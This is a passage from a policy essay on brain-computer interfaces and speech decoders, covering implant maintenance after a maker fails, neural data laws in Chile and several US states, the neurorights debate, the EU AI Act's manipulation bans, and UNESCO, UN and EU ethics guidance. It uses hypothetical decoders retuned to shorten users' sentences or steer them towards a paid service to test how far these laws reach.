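Leggett needed batteries and monitoring. Many Argus II users needed spare parts, so for them a right to repair would have had to cover hardware designs as well as code. Placing code in the public domain doesn't cancel a patent on the implant or a supplier's rights in one of its components. Saver and Saver recommend common industry standards so that, for example, different companies' implants could use the same batteries. Such standards would probably have helped Leggett more than the source code.

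The second half of the MIT proposal would require basic functions, such as walking, grasping and speaking, to run on the user's own equipment without an internet connection. This is a good rule, and the essay notes that today's clinical systems mostly run on local computers anyway. But it classes retraining a model when neural signals shift as an enhancement that a user could lose along with the company's servers. Given how quickly T5's decoder deteriorated, that is a serious mistake. Recalibration should count as a basic function, because a speech decoder that can't be refitted could meet the proposed rule on the day its maker closed and be close to useless a few weeks later.

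The essay argues that hiding code doesn't make it safe, and that the flaws in Abbott's pacemakers went unnoticed for years because the firmware was closed. Outside researchers did find those flaws, however, and the slowest part of the repair was getting the update into patients. The signing keys are a bigger concern. The essay doesn't make clear whether they would be published with the code. If they were, an implant could no longer distinguish a volunteer's repair from an intruder's software. It would be safer to publish the code and give the keys to a hospital or public body, which would test each new version before signing it. The institution holding the keys would have much of the manufacturer's old power over the decoder, so users should have a say in how that institution is run and be free to decline its updates.

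The essay doesn't discuss liability, which could stop the scheme from working. Saver and Saver point out that manufacturers already fear negligence and product liability claims when people keep using a device after a trial, without the trial's safety monitoring. A volunteer's update could silence a speech implant when its user needs an ambulance. The original company would no longer exist, the volunteer would have no insurance, and the doctor who installed the update would have departed from normal practice. Most hospitals would probably refuse to install such software. Congress could limit the liability of people who maintain an orphaned implant with reasonable care, and could pay injured users from the fund that the manufacturer set up before its trial.

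## Neural data law in Chile and the United States

Lawmakers in Chile and at least six US states have tried to give people a legal claim over their own brain activity. FDA review of an implant's safety and effectiveness does not provide one, and neither would a trust fund that could keep the implant running after its maker fails. Most of the Chilean and state laws protect neural data, the information a device obtains by measuring the nervous system. They restrict who may collect, keep and share the data, but do much less to regulate what a decoder does with it.

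### The neurorights proposal

The idea that the brain needs its own rights took shape in two papers from 2017. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, proposed four:

- Cognitive liberty, the right to use neurotechnology or to refuse it.
- Mental privacy, protection against others reading one's brain without consent.
- Mental integrity, protection against harmful interference with the brain.
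- Psychological continuity, protection against changes to one's personality that one has not agreed to.

Their test for a violation of mental integrity requires that someone directly access and manipulate a person's neural signals without informed consent, causing physical or psychological harm.

Later that year Rafael Yuste, Sara Goering and colleagues published *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* in Nature. They imagined a paralysed man in a BCI trial whose robotic hand crushes a cup and hurts an assistant while he is frustrated with the research team. He can't tell whether he or the device was responsible. Yuste, a neurobiologist at Columbia University, later founded the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for five rights: mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to mental augmentation and protection from bias.

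The right to free will is the closest match for a decoder that alters what its user says. The right to mental integrity, as Ienca and Andorno define it, fits a misused brain stimulator much better than a speech decoder with a bad objective, because the decoder doesn't alter the brain's signals, only what happens to them afterwards.

### Chile's amendment and the Emotiv headset

In October 2021, Chile became the first country to mention brain activity in its constitution. The amendment added two sentences to the clause that guarantees the right to life and to physical and psychological integrity. The first requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their life and integrity. The second requires the legislature to regulate how such technology may be used on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it.

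The amendment protects brain activity as well as data about it, so it could in principle apply to an implant that stimulates the brain. It does not list any of the Neurorights Foundation's five rights, and it leaves the details to later legislation. Congress had not yet passed the companion bill when the Supreme Court applied the amendment in 2023.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, brought the case, *Girardi v. Emotiv*. He had bought an Insight, a wireless EEG headset, from the American company Emotiv, which stored his recordings in its cloud. He could not export them because he used the free licence.

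Girardi complained that this exposed him to hacking, re-identification and commercial use of his brain data. He also objected that Emotiv could keep the data for scientific and historical research after a user closed their account. Emotiv replied that its terms explained the product and that he had expressly consented to them. It also argued that anonymised recordings were statistical data, which it could use more freely. The Santiago Court of Appeals dismissed his complaint.

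The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 9 August 2023. Chilean law requires specific consent for scientific research on people, and the court held that accepting a headset's terms does not count as that consent, even if the company later anonymises the data. It also held that the authorities should examine such technology before allowing its sale, because it reads brain activity that was once dealt with only in medical settings.

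The court found that Emotiv had violated Girardi's rights to integrity and privacy. It ordered the company to delete everything it had stored about his use of the headset, and told the health and customs authorities to assess whether the device's sale and use complied with the law.

The judgment concerned data from a consumer headset, and no one asked the court whether Emotiv's software had the right objective. Deletion was an easy remedy for Girardi because he did not depend on the headset. Someone like T15 could lose his ability to talk if the data his implanted decoder learns from were deleted.

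### Four US state laws

The first four states to act made a more modest change by adding neural data to their existing privacy laws. The table draws on those laws and on the comparison in *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025).

| State and start date | Neural data covered | Companies covered | Consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado, August 2024 | From the brain, spinal cord and other nerves, but perhaps only if used for identification | Those that handle data on more than 100,000 people a year, or profit from selling data on at least 25,000 | Required before processing |
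| California, January 2025 | From the brain, spinal cord and other nerves, unless inferred from other information | Businesses with revenue above $25 million, or that trade heavily in personal data | Not required in advance, but users can limit some uses |
| Montana, October 2025 | From the brain, spinal cord and other nerves, but not physical effects such as breathing rate | Genetic testing companies and others that handle genetic data | Express consent, plus separate consent for sharing and some new uses |
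| Connecticut, July 2026 | From the brain and spinal cord only | Any business that handles sensitive data, whatever its size | Generally required before processing |

All four definitions would cover signals from a speech implant, though there is some doubt about Colorado's. Victory (2025) points out in *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* that Colorado's law covers "biological data" only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, for identification, and decoding speech does not require identifying anyone. But the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) supports a wider reading, because it also states that biological data "includes neural data", and its opening declaration lists neural data separately without that condition. A court would have to choose between the two readings.

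Montana's law uses the broadest term, "neurotechnology data", but imposes duties only on an "entity", which Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) still defines by reference to genetic testing and genetic data. A company that makes brain implants and never handles DNA would seem to fall outside the law. This looks like a drafting error, and Victory suggests that the legislators may have carried the definition over by mistake.

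A company with a few hundred implant users would fall below Colorado's size thresholds, and below California's unless its revenue were high enough. Connecticut's law would apply to it from the first user. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-64* (2026) amends the state's privacy law again from October 2026 but leaves the definition of neural data unchanged.

All four laws give users some way to have their data deleted. In Colorado a company must also delete or anonymise sensitive data, or make it inaccessible, when a user withdraws consent. Connecticut's *Public Act No. 25-113* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025) adds a right to a portable copy, which could help a user whose implant company is failing. But the company may withhold trade secrets, and it might argue that these include the decoder's weights.

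The same law excludes a transfer of data in a bankruptcy from its definition of a sale. The buyer of a failed implant company's assets could therefore receive recordings of the company's users without the consent required for a sale.

### Medical and research exemptions

Legislators wrote these laws mainly in response to consumer headsets. Colorado's legislature found that regulators typically already treat surgical implants as medical devices, while wearables used outside medicine are largely unregulated. Montana's legislature adopted nearly the same wording.

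Connecticut's law does not apply to health information protected by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, or to identifiable information from research conducted under the rules for human subjects. It also exempts universities and nonprofit organisations. Colorado and California have broadly similar exemptions for medical and research data. Speech implants are still experimental in the United States, so the research exemptions probably cover most recordings from people who have them.

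Montana's law exempts protected health information only if the patient has given separate informed consent and the organisation lets her see and delete her neurotechnology data. In clinical research, however, participants lose the ordinary rights to access and delete their data if they sign a form that says, among other things, that they will have no right to see their neurotechnology data or have it destroyed. A trial that used this waiver would remove participants' legal right to data that the BCI Pioneers Coalition wants them to have on request.

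Users mostly can't enforce these laws themselves. State attorneys general enforce them in all four states, alongside district attorneys in Colorado and a dedicated privacy agency in California. Individuals in California can sue, but only over certain data breaches. Some bills introduced in 2026 would let individuals sue. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) lists two in Illinois and one in Vermont.

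### Bills about interference with decisions

The Vermont bill came closer than any of the four laws to regulating what a BCI does. As introduced, Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026) would have banned a manufacturer from letting its BCI "bypass the conscious decision making" of a person without specific written consent for "each and every category of action performed by the brain-computer ...". Users could have withdrawn consent at any time, through a process at least as easy as giving it. Each violation would have carried a penalty of up to $10,000.

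The House removed all of this before passing the bill. The version that the governor signed in May 2026, Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), recognises six rights:

- Mental and neural data privacy.
- Freedom of thought.
- Nondiscrimination in the development and use of neurotechnology.
- The right to change a decision about neurotechnology, and to determine how to change it.
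- Protection from interventions in the mind and from unauthorised access to, or manipulation of, brain activity.
- Protection from unauthorised changes to mental functions that are critical to personality.

The fourth comes closest of anything in these state laws to a right to refuse an update. But the act doesn't define its terms, put duties on companies or set penalties. It calls for the state's AI advisory council to recommend definitions and further protections by 15 January 2027, so the rights may gain some force later.

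Minnesota legislators had proposed a similar limit on bypassing conscious decisions, along with a right to cognitive liberty, in a bill first introduced in 2023. Pluribus News counted five states with neural data laws in mid-2026, and Minnesota was not among them. Delaware became the sixth in September. Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026) reports that the state's law adds neural data to the categories that need opt-in consent from January 2027. The law covers companies that handle data on as few as 10,000 consumers, but fewer people than that have speech implants.

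At the federal level, Senators Maria Cantwell, Chuck Schumer and Ed Markey introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. The bill would order the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study how companies use neural data, including the risk of manipulation, and to recommend rules. It would not itself give users new rights. *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (Antonopoulos, November 2026) describes federal protection as still divided among separate agencies and rules. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices involving neural data, but it judges them case by case and has no direct power to regulate medical devices.

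### An update that collects no new data

Suppose a company that sells a speech implant updates its decoder to favour short sentences, because they are faster to produce and read aloud. The update uses signals the decoder already receives, and the company collects, keeps and shares no new data.

One user tries to say "I don't really want visitors".

- With the old version, her brain signals and the language model together favour that sentence over "I don't want visitors" by 3 to 1.
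- The new version divides a sentence's odds by 4 for each extra word. The longer sentence has one extra word, so its odds drop to 3 to 4 and the shorter one wins.

Her carer might have asked what was wrong, but instead sends her sister home. To give her the best chance of a legal remedy, we assume that the company is large enough for every state's law to apply and has no medical or research exemption.

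| Provision | Does it apply to the update? | What could the user do with it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent before processing (Colorado, Connecticut, and Delaware from 2027) | Yes, but her original consent to decoding probably covers it | Withdraw consent to decoding altogether |
| Right to limit use (California) | Probably not, because decoding is the service she asked for | Little |
| Separate consent for new uses (Montana) | Probably not, because it refers to uses beyond a genetic testing product's purpose | Little |
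| Right to correct data (Connecticut) | Perhaps, if the company stores the wrong sentence | Have the stored sentence corrected |
| Right to opt out of profiling (Connecticut) | No, because it concerns decisions on matters such as loans, housing and jobs | Nothing |
| Right to delete data (all four original states) | Yes | Delete recordings that her decoder may need |
| Neurological rights (Vermont) | Perhaps, but the act sets no duties | Cite them in a complaint |

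Consent may not let her refuse only the update, although it looks like the most promising option at first. Connecticut requires consent to be specific and informed, and accepting general terms of use does not count. Running the new decoder on her signals is certainly processing, but the company would answer that she agreed to let it turn her attempted speech into text, and that it is still doing so. If a regulator accepted that, she could object only by withdrawing her consent to the decoding itself, which would stop the update and leave her unable to speak.

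California lets users limit a company to the uses of sensitive data that an "average consumer" would reasonably expect from the product. This test is unlikely to help this user, who objects that the update treats her like an average speaker, because an average consumer may well expect a speech decoder to get faster. Victory also notes that California's extra protection applies only when a company uses the data to infer characteristics about a person, and it is doubtful whether decoding a sentence counts.

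The right to correct data shows how poorly these laws fit the problem. If the company keeps a transcript, she could ask it to change "I don't want visitors" to what she meant. The company would have 45 days to respond, and could take another 45 if the request were complex. By then the visit would be over, and correcting the transcript would not stop the decoder from shortening her sentences.

Mathews and Kim note in *When Thoughts Go Digital* (2026) that Colorado and Connecticut also require companies to conduct data protection assessments for neural data. A careful assessor might notice that the update changes what people appear to say. But the company would do the assessment itself, and the assessment would not let the user refuse the update.

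Two changes to the facts would give her a stronger case. First, the company might have used users' stored recordings to train the decoder to favor short sentences. If users had agreed only to the use of those recordings for running their own decoders, the training could be a new use that needs fresh consent. Second, the company might have told users that the update made the decoder "more accurate". If it knew this was false, the FTC could treat the message as deceptive. The company could probably avoid either problem by changing its training data or its wording, and still ship the same update.

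The Vermont bill's original ban might have covered the update. The decoder substitutes a sentence she did not choose, which seems to bypass a conscious decision. However, the bill defines "consciousness bypass" as manipulating brain activity with electrical or optical stimuli, and her decoder only records brain activity. The ban doesn't use that term, so a court could have read the ban more broadly. A company might also have argued that the bill excludes systems with eye-operated buttons, like T15's, because it defines a BCI as a device that works "by means of brain activity only".

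In Chile she could use the *recurso de protección*, the fast-track procedure Girardi used, which is open to people who claim that an illegal or arbitrary act threatens certain constitutional rights. She would have to argue that software that changes her words threatens her psychological integrity. The amendment's wording allows this argument, but *Girardi v. Emotiv* gives it limited support because the court relied heavily on consent to research. She would also normally have to file within 30 days of the act or of learning about it, which is hard for someone who learns about the update late and needs the decoder to instruct a lawyer.

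If an update left every decoded sentence unchanged but started sending the user's recordings to an advertiser, the consent rules in Colorado and Connecticut would apply. Montana's would require separate consent naming the recipient if the company also handled genetic data. Sean Pauzauskie, medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, told KFF Health News that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana are meant to protect the data, not to regulate an algorithm or AI that might use it. Users need that protection, but it doesn't give them control over the decoder's objective.

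### The dispute over neurorights

Supporters of neurorights think that ordinary privacy law relies too much on people knowing what they are sharing. People can decide not to write down a thought, but Colorado's legislature found that users of neurotechnology can't choose which neural information to disclose, and may reveal things they didn't know about themselves. The silent counting that Kunz and colleagues detected is some evidence for this.

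Critics reply that existing rights are enough. Jan Christoph Bublitz, in *Novel Neurorights* (2022), argues that human rights law already protects freedom of thought, privacy and the integrity of the person, and that courts would do better to develop those rights than to adopt a loosely drafted list of new ones. *Girardi v. Emotiv* partly supports both sides. The order to delete the data could probably have rested on older Chilean rules about consent and personal data, but the court's insistence that the authorities examine the headset depended more on the idea that brain activity deserves special care. Supporters can also answer that general rights often must be made specific before anyone applies them to a new technology. Ienca and Andorno point to genetics, where international declarations added specific protections, including a right not to know one's own genetic information.

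The objection about vague definitions seems stronger. Victory observes that nearly every bodily function involves the nervous system, so a broad definition of neural data could cover typing or moving a mouse. A narrow definition can miss equally revealing information, such as a mood that software infers from heart rate and speech. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* finds that some recent bills include information inferred from behaviour and others exclude it. The proposed right to free will is even harder to define, because philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about what free will is. Supporters could reply that courts already decide whether someone signed a contract freely without resolving that disagreement, and could do the same here.

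New rights could also weaken old ones. If a legislature protects brain data by name, a company that infers people's moods from their breathing could argue that the legislature deliberately left breathing data unprotected. The argument would be easy to make in Montana, where the law expressly excludes breathing rate and pupil dilation. A clause stating that the new right does not limit any existing one would address much of this problem, though each right could still receive less attention as the list grows.

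Most of this dispute is about unwanted access to the brain. The user of a speech implant has agreed to the access, and her concern is what the software does with it. Victory advises legislators to decide which uses or outcomes a law should address and to write the law around those. This approach may help her more than either side's list of rights. For a decoder, one such outcome would be a change, made without the user's agreement, to the rule that selects her words. A law against that would not have to define neural data.

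## European and United Nations rules on AI that influences the mind

The European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems because of what they do to people's decisions, so the ban doesn't depend on a definition of neural data. *Playing with the Brain* (Chaudhuri, 2025) dates the start of the ban to 2 February 2025. The Act's preamble mentions brain implants and headsets in a passage reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 29*. It states that "machine-brain interfaces" could make manipulation easier because they give more control over the stimuli a person receives.

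### Testing the ban on a decoder

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) covers anyone who sells an AI system, puts it into service or uses it professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain what a regulator has to show:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
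- They appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, which leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
- The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

All of these elements must be present. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Suppose a company sells a speech implant and also runs a video service on which doctors charge €40 a call. It retunes the decoder to multiply by 6 the odds of any sentence that opens the service. A user tries to say "call my doctor". Based on her brain signals and the language model, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of that sentence over "call a doctor", which opens the service. The retuning changes the odds to 6 to 4 in favour of "call a doctor", so her phone connects her to a doctor she doesn't know.

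The technique is the easiest element to prove. The Commission calls a technique manipulative if it is designed or intended to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, and the multiplier has no other purpose. The decoder is arguably deceptive too, because the screen presents a sentence as hers when it was selected according to the company's preference. "Subliminal" fits less well, because most of the Commission's examples are stimuli too brief or faint to notice, and the decoder only records. The term would better suit an implant that lifted its user's mood whenever an offer appeared. The Commission's one detailed example of a brain interface is a game headset that secretly trains a player's brain to reveal things such as bank details.

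The company can't avoid the second element by describing its product as a speech aid, because the Commission distinguishes a system's objective from its "intended purpose", the use the maker states in its instructions and sales material. The software may even have acquired the objective by itself. If the company trained its suggestion menu to raise revenue, and the menu learned to put the paid service first late in the evening when the user was tired, the ban could apply even though no engineer had planned that behavior. Only "merely incidental" manipulation is exempt, and only if the company took suitable precautions. None of the American state laws contains a similar test of a system's objective.

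An impaired decision is harder to show. The woman had already decided to call her own doctor when the software replaced her decision. A strict court could hold that the ban protects people from being talked into things, and that a device that carries out the wrong instruction is merely defective. But the Commission reads the Act as also covering software that makes people behave in ways they otherwise would not. Once the stranger appears on the screen, the woman must also decide whether to hang up and start again or go ahead with the call. The Commission considers understanding how a system may affect one's behaviour part of an informed decision, and she lacks that understanding if she doesn't know about the multiplier. A regulator might well accept this argument, though the Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

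A milder scheme would fit this element better. If the decoder did not change her sentences but always listed the paid service first in the correction menu, it would influence her decision directly. But it would also look much more like advertising, and under the recital, legitimate advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

The case would most likely fail the requirement of significant harm. Three unwanted calls a month would cost the woman €1,440 a year. The Commission's criteria include the severity and duration of a harm, whether it accumulates or can be reversed, and how vulnerable the affected people are. The sum might qualify for someone living on a disability pension, and a misdirected call in an emergency could do far more harm. If the service were free and the company wanted only her attention, she would lose control of her words just as often. But the Commission lists physical,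 psychological, financial and economic harms, so losing authorship of a sentence would count only if it led to one of these. The ban would be even less likely to cover an update that shortened her sentences to save time, because that would not manipulate anyone.

A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), may help her more. It covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if the person's ability to make an informed decision isn't impaired. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that influences people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products. The Commission also counts physical susceptibility as a vulnerability, so the woman's paralysis could qualify even though it doesn't weaken her judgement, and she has no other way to voice an objection. The regulator would still need to show significant harm,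 although the Commission accepts that a harm may be significant for a disabled person but not for others.

The company might respond by disclosing the multiplier. The Commission encourages transparency and user control as ways to stay within the law. However, the recital also covers people who know about a technique and still can't resist it, which describes someone who can speak only through the decoder. A switch that turned off the multiplier but left the decoder running would be a much better response than disclosure.

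The recital says the ban does not apply to lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, for example by obtaining the patient's explicit consent. That should cover a clinician who adjusts a stimulator to change how a patient moves, but not a decoder that generates business for a video service. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not temporary testing for the intended purpose in real-world conditions outside a laboratory. A company's home trial seems to fit that description, so the ban may already protect its participants. A separate exemption covers university systems built solely for scientific research.

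### How the AI Act and device law fit together

An implant sold in the EU must also comply with the Medical Devices Regulation, which requires an independent body to assess the implant's safety and performance before sale. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. AI is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs outside assessment. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that the 2026 negotiations over amending the Act left AI-enabled medical devices in the high-risk category.

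DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* explains that the assessment under the AI Act follows the procedure set by device law. Like the American change control plan, the Act lets the maker of a decoder that keeps learning specify future changes at the first assessment, so that those changes don't trigger a new one.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrows the term "safety component" to exclude AI meant solely for purposes such as user assistance or convenience. A company might describe a language model this way to claim the exclusion. That claim should fail for a decoder, which is part of the medical device itself, but it could succeed for a separate app that rewrites the decoder's text on a user's own phone.

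Even if all the high-risk duties applied, there would be a gap in what patients are told, because the Act directs much of the required information to the "deployer", the organisation or professional using the system. The Commission notes that someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes is not a deployer. A freelance translator with a speech implant would therefore be a deployer when she negotiates a fee but not when she talks to her daughter. The instructions would probably go to her clinic. Device law requires manufacturers to inform patients about their implants, but mainly about warnings, expected lifetime and safe use.

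The Act also applies only to AI, not to software that simply follows rules written by people, so Medtronic's threshold-based stimulator would probably fall under device law alone. The EU would then regulate a cursor decoder more heavily than an implant that can affect its user's mood.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the amendments did not change the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. They did postpone the high-risk duties, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates.

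| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Bans on manipulation and on exploiting disability | In force since February 2025 |
| Medical Devices Regulation | In force |
| Marking of AI-generated audio and text | In force, for older systems since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone AI, such as hiring software | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

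It is unclear whether the marking duty applies to speech implants, since the voice is synthetic but the words are supposed to be the user's. The Act exempts software that doesn't substantially alter a person's input. Whether a decoder qualifies could depend on how much weight it gives its language model.

The Commission can also limit high-risk duties that duplicate product law, provided the overall level of protection stays the same. It has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the necessary acts, according to the amended text on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website.

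The postponed duties may never apply to implants. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to incorporate the AI requirements into device law, while the Council, which represents national governments, wanted both laws to apply in parallel. MedTech Europe, the industry association, acknowledges that the Council prevailed and is now pursuing the matter in a separate reform of device law, which the Commission proposed in December 2025. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the proposal would move medical devices to a different list in the Act's annex, and the high-risk duties would apply to them only if a later act required it.

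Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote on the reform in December.

Supporters want to reduce delays in patients' access to devices, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists among the problems the reform is meant to solve. In *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), Health Action International objected to the same move when Parliament considered it in earlier negotiations, because devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk duties. TÜV-Verband, which represents testing organisations with a commercial interest in more testing, warns that the committee's exemptions from the AI Act could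 create new risks for patients. Two laws covering the same safety risks do impose extra work, as the industry says. But device law mostly covers whether a product is safe and performs as its maker intends, and the decoder with the multiplier would perform exactly as its maker intends.

The move could also exempt high-risk AI in implants from the Act's ban on manipulation, if Article 2(2) is read literally. The 2026 amendments have already transferred machinery to the other list, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that only the provisions mentioned in Article 2(2) now apply to it. As adopted in 2024, that article does not mention the bans in Article 5, which include the one on manipulation. Parliament could prevent this exemption with a single sentence.

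### UNESCO's Recommendation

In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It entered into force on 12 November (Smedley, 2025), but it isn't legally binding (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*). UNESCO's constitution requires governments to submit a recommendation to their competent authorities within a year, but they don't have to adopt any of it, and a user can't sue a company for ignoring it.

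The Recommendation's scope is wider than the AI Act's. A UNESCO brochure defines neurotechnology as all devices, systems and procedures that interact with the human nervous system, which includes closed-loop stimulators whether or not they use AI. The Recommendation also applies from design to disposal, so it would cover what happened to Rita Leggett's implant. This principle is useful for long-term support, but someone still has to fund that support, including batteries.

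UN News (2025) explains the Recommendation's idea of freedom of thought as people keeping control over their mind and body. Dafna Feinholz of UNESCO told UN News that "Humans have to be in the loop" and called for transparency and redress. Her first demand doesn't specify which humans, so a clinician who sets a stimulator's thresholds would satisfy it even if the patient had no say in them.

In a press release reproduced in IT Edge News' *Ethics of neurotechnology*, UNESCO calls for better regulation of products that may influence behaviour or foster addiction, and insists on explicit consent and full transparency. These demands would cover the multiplier even if the video service were free. A government acting on them could write a national law without the AI Act's threshold of significant harm.

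### The European Group on Ethics on infrastructure

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published the Ethics Advice Mechanism's statement *Governing neuro-AI* on 8 September 2026. The group argues that data rules alone can't govern neuro-AI. Devices, models, cloud services, interfaces and business practices together determine what a system does, and the group calls this combination a neuro-AI infrastructure.

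The decoder with the multiplier supports this argument. The implant company might never touch the multiplier. It could sign a marketing agreement with an outside video service, which could then pay the language model's supplier to favour certain phrases. The supplier's cloud server would start returning those phrases, but the implant would stay the same and nobody would collect new data. A regulator who examined only the implant, or only the recordings, would find nothing unusual.

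ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) summarises the group's recommendations:

- Define and strengthen the protection of neural data and of inferences drawn from it.
- Develop "brain foundation models", general models trained on brain recordings, and the infrastructure around them responsibly.
- Protect people from disproportionate control when others use neural data or inferences in consequential contexts.
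- Build public-interest capacity in Europe to govern this infrastructure.
- Check whether existing EU rules are fit for neuro-AI.

The first of these still concerns data governance. The check of existing rules could be the most useful in the short run, because it could reveal whether device law and the AI Act leave steering decoders uncovered. But Parliament may vote on the device reform before anyone begins the check.

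The group concedes that many of the capabilities it discusses "remain unevenly developed" across technologies, and it wants rules proportionate to what the technologies can do now and what they might plausibly do later. It worries most about systems that infer hidden mental states, personalise their influence and shape thinking through continuous feedback. The decoder in T15's home and a stimulator that tracks a single rhythm do considerably less than that. The decoder that researchers trained on six people is at most a small step towards a brain foundation model.

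The group's claim that neuro-AI systems "differ fundamentally" from conventional digital ones also seems too strong. A social media feed already infers what its users feel, adapts to them and influences them. A better reason for special rules is that people can close an app, while someone with a speech implant may have no other way to talk.

### When the state wants to set the objective

Inside BCI (2026) describes a brain-wave test that police in India have used since the 2000s. A suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about a crime while software looks for signs that the suspect experienced the events. The investigators control the software's objective. They use apparent experience of the crime as a proxy for guilt, and somebody has to decide how strong a signal must be to count.

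Suppose one of ten suspects committed a crime, and a test flags 90% of guilty people and 20% of innocent ones. On average it will flag 0.9 guilty suspects and 1.8 innocent ones, so two thirds of the people it flags are innocent. A higher threshold for flagging someone would flag fewer innocent people but miss more guilty ones. Investigators under pressure to close the case might prefer the lower threshold.

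In a binding 2010 ruling, India's Supreme Court held that forcing someone to take a related brain-wave test violates the constitutional protection against self-incrimination, and that the results can't by themselves be admitted as evidence. Testing remains legal with consent recorded before a magistrate, and some suspects request it, hoping to clear their names.

In a report to the General Assembly dated 27 August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made ten recommendations to all countries on neurotechnology in justice systems. He said states should prohibit all compulsory or coercive use, including brain-based lie detection, software said to read thoughts or memories, and neuromodulation (altering the activity of the nervous system). They should exclude neural data obtained through torture or ill-treatment from any proceedings, and require independent scientific review of other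 neural data used as evidence. Consent should be revocable, and people should have access to an independent lawyer. The recommendations don't bind governments and have no timetable.

The requirement that consent be revocable would matter most for an implant that stimulates the brain. Suppose a court offers a violent offender early release if he accepts a stimulator that suppresses a brain signal associated with anger. He may sign willingly, but the state has chosen which signal to suppress, and his consent is barely revocable because he returns to prison if he switches the device off.

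Guterres also asks states to give neural data the highest level of legal protection, and warns that authorities may gain access to data from consumer devices. Recordings from a speech implant could be more revealing, because they might include sentences that a person tried out but decided not to send.

### What each instrument can reach

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Whom it addresses | What it reaches |
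| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act's bans | Yes | Companies and professional users, including police | Manipulative objectives and effects, if significant harm is likely |
| AI Act's high-risk duties | From August 2028, unless the device reform removes them | Mainly companies that supply AI | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Medical Devices Regulation | Yes | Mainly manufacturers | Safety, and performance for the stated purpose |
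| UNESCO's Recommendation | No | Governments, researchers and companies | Objectives, data and harm, as principles |
| European Group on Ethics' statement | No | The European Commission | The whole chain that shapes an objective |
| UN Secretary-General's report | No | UN member states | The state's own objectives in justice systems, and data |

The documents with the widest reach are not legally binding, so a European whose decoder steered her towards its maker's service would have to rely mainly on the AI Act's bans. She could complain to a market surveillance authority, which could investigate the company. None of these instruments clearly entitles her to refuse the update that introduced the steering or to get the earlier version back.

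In the 2026 amendments, EU legislators banned AI that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and a regulator doesn't have to prove significant harm in each case. A similar rule for implants could forbid companies from making a decoder favour anyone's commercial interests without the user's explicit consent. The woman with the speech implant would then not have to prove that being connected to the wrong doctor had caused her significant harm.

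## Proposals for a decoder that owes loyalty to its user

Companies that sell AI assistants are starting to invest in brain interfaces. On 15 January 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it was backing Merge Labs, a new research company. Its *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says future interfaces will benefit from "AI operating systems that can interpret intent" when signals are limited and noisy. OpenAI also promised to work with Merge on foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks.

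Merge raised $252 million. OpenAI was the largest contributor, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*. OpenAI has not said how much it contributed.

Merge is a long way from having a product. It plans to read brain activity with ultrasound, using proteins that make neurons' activity easier to detect, and without placing implants in brain tissue. Users might still need surgery. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, which draws on interviews with the founders, suggests that the first device might sit under the skull, on the brain's outer membrane. Getting the proteins into neurons would presumably take gene therapy, and no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. The founders expect to start with patients and expect the work to take many years. In September, Butterfly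 Network (2026), an ultrasound company, announced a partnership with Merge.

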